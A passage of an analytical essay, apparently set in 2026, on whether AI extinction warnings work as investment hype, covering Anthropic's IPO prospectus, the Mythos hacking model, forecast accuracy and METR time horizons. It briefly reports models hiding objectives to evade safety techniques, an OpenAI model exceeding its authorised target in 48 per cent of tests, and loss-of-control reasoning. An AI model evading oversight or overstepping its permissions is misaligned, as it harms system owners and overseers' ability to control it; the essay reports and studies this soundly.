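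Extinction isn't in the table because it barely affects the choice between investments. If everyone dies, government bonds, gold and cash become as worthless as shares in an AI company, so an investor would have done no better by putting the money elsewhere. Smaller disasters matter more to that choice, because a failure that bankrupts one company may leave its competitors in business.

Fear of extinction could still affect prices across the whole economy, as the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. Higher rates make distant profits worth less today, which would hurt AI companies more than most because so much of their value depends on those profits.

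### What Anthropic told its investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it has to publish a prospectus that explains what could go wrong, and investors can sue if it misstates or leaves out something important. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argued that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss for five years, and had helped the company stand out as the careful laboratory. In a prospectus, the site argued, Anthropic would have to answer for what it said about danger to people deciding whether to buy its shares.

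Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October. On the first page, Anthropic told investors that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance their financial interests against its purpose of developing AI responsibly. Further in, it wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people in its organisation shared this concern, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also said that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which might make it less able to measure whether they were aligned. It doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

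Anthropic therefore warned both the public and investors of danger, but it used a drier tone with investors. In public, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) compares Amodei's September warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within a year with the prospectus, where Anthropic wrote that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot". He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission but otherwise sound like a normal company.

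Anthropic toned down its warnings in the prospectus, which would be odd if it thought that fear sold shares. Its lawyers may have been responsible, since a dramatic forecast in a prospectus could lead to a lawsuit if it proved wrong. Mowshowitz also noticed that the company still wouldn't slow down on its own, and investors could take this as reassurance that it wouldn't give up profits while its competitors carried on.

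The length of the warnings is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. But companies have a strong reason to list too many risks, because investors can sue over a risk the company left out much more easily than over one it described. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary matters, such as keeping staff and complying with regulations.

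One disclosure could have frightened investors or encouraged them. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company first told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November, in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It hadn't observed the doubling in its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though the company wasn't certain of this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

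Someone worried about safety would read the November statement as a sign that AI may soon improve faster than people can check it, while an investor would read it as a sign that the company's research is about to speed up. Mowshowitz sees recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company told investors that without it, the company would lose to its rivals. The prospectus therefore presents one development as both a hazard and a source of profit. Because the November statement rests on what the company expects, investors had to trust its judgement, which leaves room for hype, although they could compare the statement with later models.

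The disclosures didn't stop Anthropic's shares from selling well. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had expected to charge between $70 and $78 a share but charged $83, and that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering. The previous record was SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale counts against the administration's idea that the alarm threatens the AI boom, but it doesn't show that the alarm helped, because buyers were also looking at Anthropic's revenue. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) says the sale went ahead "despite" public anxiety about AI.

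### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft once made large payments depend on AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, except for AGI. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the two companies had privately defined AGI as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and that OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so.

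OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to say that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft had a reason to doubt it. In a February 2025 podcast interview, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking."

The clause now seems to be gone, as The Decoder reported. The programmer Simon Willison, who followed its wording on his blog, found that the companies still described the definition as unchanged on 27 February (Willison, 2026). Two months later, OpenAI announced in *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Quartz (2026) explained that Microsoft no longer has to judge whether OpenAI has achieved AGI to know what either company owes. OpenAI still pays 20 per cent of its revenue, up to an unpublished total.

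The clause shows that "AGI" can be a commercial term as well as a scientific one. But it tied money to what AI might achieve, and neither company would have earned more under it by calling AGI dangerous. The clause's removal also fits badly with Belsunces Gonçalves's theory that vagueness about AGI helps to attract investors. OpenAI said that the new terms gave both companies "greater predictability", so the vagueness had apparently become a problem with billions of dollars at stake.

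### Share prices after the Mythos announcement

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case of a company saying that its product was too dangerous to sell. Outside testers also found the model unusually good at hacking. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, under which only about 40 organisations could use the model, and only to defend computer systems. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, so stock-market investors could react only by trading shares in other companies.

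Share prices moved in both directions. In late March, after Fortune revealed that Claude Mythos existed, shares in the security company CrowdStrike fell 7 per cent in a day and its competitor Palo Alto Networks fell 6 per cent. According to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*, CrowdStrike then rose 6.2 per cent and Palo Alto almost 5 per cent when Anthropic named them as partners in Project Glasswing. Two days later, an index of American software shares fell 3.1 per cent, according to *US software stocks fall as Anthropic's new AI model revives disruption fears* (Chauhan and Carew, 2026), and several security companies, including CrowdStrike, lost between 4.7 and 7.7 per cent that morning. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* noted that the fall might surprise people, given how many large technology companies were working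 with Anthropic.

Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto each rose more than 70 per cent between April and the end of May, and *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector* credits the model with renewing investors' enthusiasm. Depending on the week chosen, a researcher could use the same announcement to show that fear of AI hurts security companies or that it helps them.

One analyst's comment does support the hype critics. Michael O'Rourke of JonesTrading told Reuters that if Mythos was as powerful as Anthropic said, AI was still making "incredible progress" compared with older software companies. He took a warning as evidence of commercial strength, just as the critics say investors do. But this warning was about hacking, and people could check it. Anthropic had reported that Mythos found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and others could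 examine those flaws. An investor could reasonably think better of Anthropic after hearing this, but it is less clear why anyone should after hearing that an unspecified future model might kill everyone.

Withholding Mythos may also have helped Anthropic to sell things later. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, told Fortune that working closely with partners "plays really well" with the people who run security at large companies (Nolan 2026, *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*). In the same article, security researcher Richard Whaling agreed that people could misuse Mythos, but suspected that Anthropic also lacked the computing power to offer it to everyone. If he was right, the warning let the company present a shortage as a precaution. But withholding the model also cost Anthropic money, because it offered to pay the first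 $100 million of its partners' bills and gave up whatever the public would have paid in the meantime.

### What investors say about extinction

In September, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, reporters asked analysts and investors whether they cared about an AI apocalypse. Naveen Sarma of the credit rating company S&P answered "No", and said that the end of civilization didn't usually come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said that investors were focused on revenue. But he also described how a warning could raise money. If AI is dangerous, he said, companies and governments have to buy AI to defend themselves, so optional spending becomes compulsory. He said that a company would want this kind of attention while presenting itself to investors.

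Others interviewed for Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) were less sure. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, described his colleagues as "all over the map" and said some feared the White House would take part of the company and leave shareholders with less. The 48 per cent cut in the invented example represents this risk, and Anthropic listed nationalization among the political risks in its prospectus. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about ordinary failures with financial consequences. He pointed to a faulty CrowdStrike update a few years ago that wiped out a good part of the company's stock market value.

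These interviews show that some professionals find the critics' mechanism believable. They don't show how many investors have acted on it, and Singh may understand what should move a share price but not know what actually moved it.

Nobody seems to have published a survey or an event study that isolates the effect of extinction warnings on investment. An event study compares a share's movement just after some news with the movement expected from the rest of the market. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, comes closest. It examines US bonds around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term interest rates fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. The economists suggest that investors had come to expect slower growth, or had come to think extinction and enormous wealth were both less likely.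 We wouldn't expect rates to fall if each new model had convinced the market that AGI was near. But a model release differs from a warning, and interest rates respond to many things.

Coxon's resignation would have been a good test because it was sudden and came with no new product. Stocks fell during the alarm that followed, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded, so nobody can tell from market prices how his posts affected either company's value. Now that Anthropic's shares are trading, researchers could study the next resignation. They could also adapt Hoes and Gilardi's experiment by giving professional investors the same company's accounts, with or without a warning, and asking what they would pay.

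### Revenue as the rival explanation

Without such a study, the main alternative to the idea that fear raised Anthropic's price is that the company's growth did. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed the company's lead in June largely to its early focus on business customers. Particle News reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning a year's revenue at the current rate, rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the end of May. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year.

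| 2026 | Value investors put on Anthropic | Annualised revenue | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| End of May | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| 19 November, at the offer price | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |
| 19 November, at the opening price | $2.0 trillion | $68 billion | 29 |

Between February and the offer in November, Anthropic's valuation rose about fourfold while its revenue rose almost fivefold. During those months Anthropic withheld Mythos, Coxon resigned, Hubinger said that AI might kill everyone and Amodei called for a slowdown. If these events had made investors much keener, they should have paid more for each dollar of revenue, but at the offer price they paid a little less. The last row of the table shows a jump on the first day of trading, but shares often rise that day because banks tend to set the offer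 price low, and nobody had issued a striking new warning that morning.

The comparison can't rule out an effect. Investors usually pay less for each dollar of revenue as a company gets larger and its growth slows, so the ratio might have fallen further without the warnings. The November figures also use revenue from July to September, and Anthropic was probably earning more by the time it sold its shares. If Singh is right, fear may also have increased revenue by persuading businesses to buy AI for their own protection.

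News about revenue did affect opinion of Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, the company's value on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, fell by about 4 per cent when early third-quarter figures suggested slower growth. He thought the fall would have been larger if traders hadn't already known the company was having a difficult summer.

Revenue in the full results was slightly higher than the early figure of $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz had described as growth of "only" 45 per cent over three months. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that spending $5 billion on short-term computing capacity had turned the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

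Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company can meet its commitments only if it keeps growing very fast. Investors who buy in at a valuation of $1.5 trillion are therefore betting on a business much larger than the present one. They need to believe much of the story about AI's promise, but they don't necessarily need to hear about extinction.

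### The bubble debate

Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have worried about the share prices of AI companies for more than a year. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, said the risk of a sharp fall in markets had increased and prices looked stretched, especially for technology companies focused on AI. The same day Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said share prices were heading towards the levels of the internet boom 25 years earlier. In December the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half of it coming from outside the large technology companies, mostly as debt. With that much debt, a fall in AI shares would hurt lenders as well as shareholders.

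Others were calmer. Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, said in October 2025 that the AI boom differed from the internet boom because the leading companies had real earnings. The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought a crash was possible but less likely to bring down the financial system, partly because companies had paid for most of their investment without borrowing. In January 2026, the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, together with tighter credit, could cut global growth that year by 0.4 percentage points.

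Both sides have since gained evidence. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown almost fivefold since February, which supports Powell, but its spending commitments reflect how much growth the industry has already assumed. Investors also became more cautious in the autumn. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target by $10 billion during a sell-off of AI shares in October. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic completed its record sale.

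The central banks' warnings concerned prices, debt and earnings, and the officials didn't suggest that fear of extinction had inflated the market. But the Bank of England said disappointing progress in AI was one thing that could lower prices. Someone who predicts superintelligence within a few years is also telling investors not to expect that disappointment, so an extinction warning might help keep prices up in a nervous market. Such warnings didn't prevent October's sell-off, which came about seven weeks after Coxon's resignation.

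## Were the claims about AI's abilities inflated?

An extinction warning counts as hype only if it exaggerates the abilities AI has or will soon have. Nobody can yet check predictions about 2030, but many of the people who make them also forecast what AI would do by 2025 or 2026, and anyone can now compare those forecasts with what happened.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. Anyone who expected the advances they promised within six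 months to take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined a panel of forecasters and predicted scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. He was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, but his predictions were still far too low.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
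|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro programming score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and since he couldn't tell whether that would last, he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20.

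AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations for fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a study of the panel Todd joined, gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. Gary Marcus had called a bullish 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy".

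The panel study also reported that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Over the next year the company leaders turned out to be closer to the truth than the experts, though a reader in 2025 could reasonably have taken the gap as evidence of hype.

Some famous forecasts about AI did miss their deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September and counted only one as a success, a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The four it marked wrong were Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

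That verdict is much harsher than Todd's, partly because of how the site scores forecasts. It counts a forecast that comes true eight months late as a miss, just like one that never comes true, while Todd asks how late it was. The site also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful. But Hinton's forecast is awkward for anybody who relies on his judgement about extinction, since hospitals still employ radiologists five years after his deadline.

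The boldest forecast is still unresolved. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

Todd has an interest in the result too. In March 2025 he argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and readers accused him of believing company hype. Eighteen months is also a short test, since someone who always promises rapid progress will look like a good forecaster whenever progress is rapid. The companies' leaders were nearly right about what AI could do, but Todd agrees with most forecasters that it has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output.

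*AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI going wrong, also contained figures that people could check. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote it after leaving OpenAI. It describes AI taking over its own development during 2027, and in one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In July they raised this to about 75 per cent. At the lower figure, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, or later if companies couldn't keep adding computers and staff as quickly. They were grading their own work, but Todd also considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. Most experts at the time thought it wild, but it moderately overstated the speed of progress.

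### What a time horizon measures

People who think superintelligence is near often point to a chart from METR, the organisation that investigated the attack Amodei described in September. The chart shows "time horizons", which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced as a way of expressing AI's ability in human terms. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

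p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person would take, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so a model with a horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

Succeeding half the time isn't good enough for most work, so METR also calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which is much shorter. If β is 1, for example, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent one.

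In March 2025 the best 50 per cent horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

These estimates have become less precise as models have improved, because METR has few very long tasks and sometimes has to guess how long a task would take a person. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra decided she had been much too cautious (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But METR's margin of error for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November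 figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although it comes from different tasks.

Another problem with the chart is that equal multiples of task length aren't equal gains in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that, for AI, a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive than it looked, but the objection applies less to recent models, which passed that range some time ago and have kept improving quickly.

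### Benchmarks and real work

The best evidence that the charts overstate AI's abilities comes from the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives data on how the company's own researchers use AI. Its agents completed 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The best models had a similar success rate on METR's tasks that would take a person 27 hours.

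In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with his own estimates of the length of task AI could complete, which he extrapolated from models' scores on other benchmarks. By his extrapolation, at the beginning of September AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which works out at about 12 minutes. He also found that the gap between the two was growing.

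Part of the gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. A benchmark needs clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, while a researcher may give an agent a vague request or an idea that could never work. If a fifth of the tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80 per cent of the time, and its 80 per cent horizon would be almost useless as a measure of its ability. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less data, is far ahead. But his main point still holds despite both, because most jobs involve a lot of vague requests.

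METR found a similar weakness when it tested judgement. It asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well in mathematics and programming. This is harder when nobody knows for months whether an answer was good, as when a scientist chooses what to study next.

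OpenAI's optimistic claims look more inflated beside these results than many of the warnings do. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a September press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with those words. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Three days later, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company announced that it had met its target of building an automated "research intern" by September, meaning a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had set the target, defined the term and measured the result itself. Finishing fewer than half of the afternoon-sized tasks would be a poor record for a human intern, even if some of the longer ones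 turned out well.

Outsiders can't yet check the claim that matters most to Amodei's warning, that AI is speeding up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal evidence and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the methods work, Anthropic had a good reason to keep them secret, but a company that was exaggerating could give the same reason.

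### GPT-2, biology and Claude Mythos

The usual example of exaggerated caution is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. Newspapers reported that the company had built an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

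By later standards, GPT-2 was a weak model whose text often drifted off topic. People later used AI for spam and propaganda, but with much better models. OpenAI was wrong about how dangerous GPT-2 was, though it had described the staged release partly as an experiment in being careful, and the delay did the public very little harm. The model also received far more attention than one of its quality normally would have, which is why critics still bring it up.

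Claims about biology are harder to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. That summer researchers recruited 153 novices for a randomised trial in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that help from AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed them, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet.

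Handling cells and liquids takes practice, and a chatbot can't do it for anyone. The result suggests that models which score well on written biology questions may give a beginner much less help in the laboratory. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the group with AI did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The trial also tested novices, so it is weak evidence about what AI could do for a trained biologist, and it doesn't cover 2026 models. Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule the danger out, so readers who concluded that chatbots were already helping beginners make weapons believed more than the company had claimed.

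Claude Mythos Preview is a counterexample to the charge that claims about AI's abilities were inflated. When Anthropic withheld it in April because of its skill at hacking, sceptics had reason to be suspicious of a company describing its own product as dangerously good. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, a post for the security company Airbus Protect, told security specialists to "look past the marketing". But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to the model. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that AISI had been giving AI models the same hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos fairly with earlier systems.

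AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which requires a model to break into a target and find a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Sceptics could point to the easier, apprentice-level challenges. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos completed more than 85 per cent of these, about the same as several other models.

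The second test was a simulated attack on a company's network. It had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed another simulation, which involved industrial equipment. AISI warned that its simulated networks had no active defenders and didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so it couldn't say whether Mythos could successfully attack a well-defended system.

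Later models removed some of that doubt. In May a newer version of Mythos finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI had underestimated the pace of improvement. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had revised this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

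In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke into a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, the network again had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Still, eight months after the argument over Mythos, AI could break into a much harder target without human help.

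Anthropic had therefore described Mythos's abilities fairly accurately. But Mythos may not have been as exceptional as the publicity suggested, since a competitor's model nearly matched it within weeks.

### Whether a dangerous machine needs goals

A model could be as capable as the warnings say and still have no tendency to turn against people. Richard Seymour makes an argument of this kind in Jacobin. He allows that researchers may talk as if a language model had goals, because this often predicts what it will do in tests. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the "intentional stance", which we take when we say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. But for Seymour, such a goal is only a regular pattern in the output of a machine that people built, and it doesn't cause anything.

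Seymour thinks the extinction argument depends on forgetting this. Its proponents take a goal that researchers have ascribed to a model and treat it as a real force inside the machine that can produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off or acquiring resources. We might similarly say that water wants to run downhill, but nobody worries that it will make plans to get there. He adds that a language model is a fixed function that has no inner life and does nothing between uses.

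The usual reply is that a machine can do harm without having goals in Seymour's sense. A chess program doesn't need desires or an inner life to give up a bishop now, win a rook six moves later and beat a human opponent. Similarly, if a company trains an AI agent to finish tasks and one of them requires a password, the agent may get hold of the password as a step toward finishing, whether or not we call that step a goal.

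An agent program runs the model over and over, saves the model's notes and feeds them back in, so the whole system can follow a plan for hours even though the model itself is a fixed function. That the model doesn't change is therefore weak evidence that the claims about AI's abilities were inflated.

OpenAI has measured this sort of behaviour without settling the philosophical question. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. If Sol broke into a computer, it would harm the owner whether or not it had goals.

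Seymour's objection does weaken a later step in the extinction argument. Taking a password to finish a task is a much smaller act than concealing a plan for months and then seizing power. If a model's "goal" is only a summary of how it behaved in certain tests, we can't assume that the same pattern would continue in a situation so unlike them, and this applies equally to GPT-6 Astra's good behaviour.

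### From ability to loss of control

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart, which people often treat as a countdown to disaster, doesn't measure the likelihood of an AI takeover or how many jobs AI could replace. The same is true of nearly everything in Todd's comparison. To lose control of AI, people would have to build a system capable of overpowering them, the system would have to act against them, and they would have to fail to stop it. Accurate forecasts of test scores are relevant mainly to the first of these conditions.

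Suppose Anna and Ben both think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will soon be able to overpower humanity. Anna thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI with this ability would use it, so she puts the overall risk at 10 per cent. Ben puts that chance at 0.2 per cent, so his estimate of the overall risk is 0.1 per cent. If new results convince them both that AI will certainly have the ability, their estimates double to 20 per cent and 0.2 per cent, but Anna's is still a hundred times Ben's. Better benchmarks can't settle their disagreement, because it is about how such an AI would behave and how well people would supervise it.

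A third person, Carla, agrees with Anna about how such an AI would behave but thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that anyone will build one soon. Her estimate of the risk is 0.2 per cent, the same as Ben's new one. If the results persuade her that the chance of someone building one soon is 50 per cent, her estimate of the risk rises to 10 per cent. Critics who dismissed the warnings mainly because they thought AI was too weak are in Carla's position. Since 2025, they have had much more reason to change their minds than critics who doubted that a capable AI would turn on people.

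Accurate forecasts of AI's abilities are also only modest evidence that the forecaster understands the risk of catastrophe. People who predict test scores find out within a year or two whether they were right and can learn from their mistakes, as Todd and Cotra did, but nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting human extinction.

### How a technology that works can still produce a bubble

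Investors may have paid too much for AI even if it can do most of what its makers said it would. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the European think tank CFG, concludes that real technical breakthroughs and speculative hype coexist in AI, as they have in other technologies.

In the 1840s British investors rushed to buy shares in new railway companies. Trains carried people and goods faster and more cheaply than anything before them, as the companies had promised. But investors paid for far more lines than passengers could support, some serving the same towns, and by 1850 railway shares had fallen about two-thirds from their peak. Companies never built around a third of the lines Parliament had authorised, though trains still run on many of the others.

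The internet boom of the late 1990s ended in much the same way. Cisco made equipment that directs traffic across the internet, and in March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Investors were right about the internet. Cisco's customers needed more and more of its equipment, and its annual revenue roughly tripled over the next 25 years. But those who bought shares at the peak paid too much, and the shares didn't return to that price until December 2025.

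Competition can produce the same result even if a technology arrives on time and does everything its makers promised. Suppose investors value an AI company at $1 trillion because they expect it to make a profit of $50 billion a year by replacing office work. The AI does the work perfectly, but so do the models of three competitors, one of which anyone can download. The competitors cut their prices, and the company's annual profit reaches only $10 billion. If investors still pay 20 times annual profit, the company is now worth $200 billion, and its shareholders have lost four-fifths of their money even though its customers have gained enormously.

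A crash in AI shares therefore wouldn't prove that extinction warnings had exaggerated what AI could do. Investors might only have been wrong to expect a few companies to keep profits that went to their customers instead. Several years of rising share prices wouldn't prove the warnings accurate either, because those prices depend on what investors expect companies to earn, and companies could earn a great deal from a perfectly obedient AI.

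## Officials accused of passing on company claims

Many people will trust a forecast about AI more when a government official repeats it, because they assume civil servants have checked it against other evidence. If the official took the forecast from AI companies without checking it, those companies get a free endorsement that looks independent. Critics have accused officials in Europe and the United States of repeating company claims in this way.

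### Von der Leyen's budget speech

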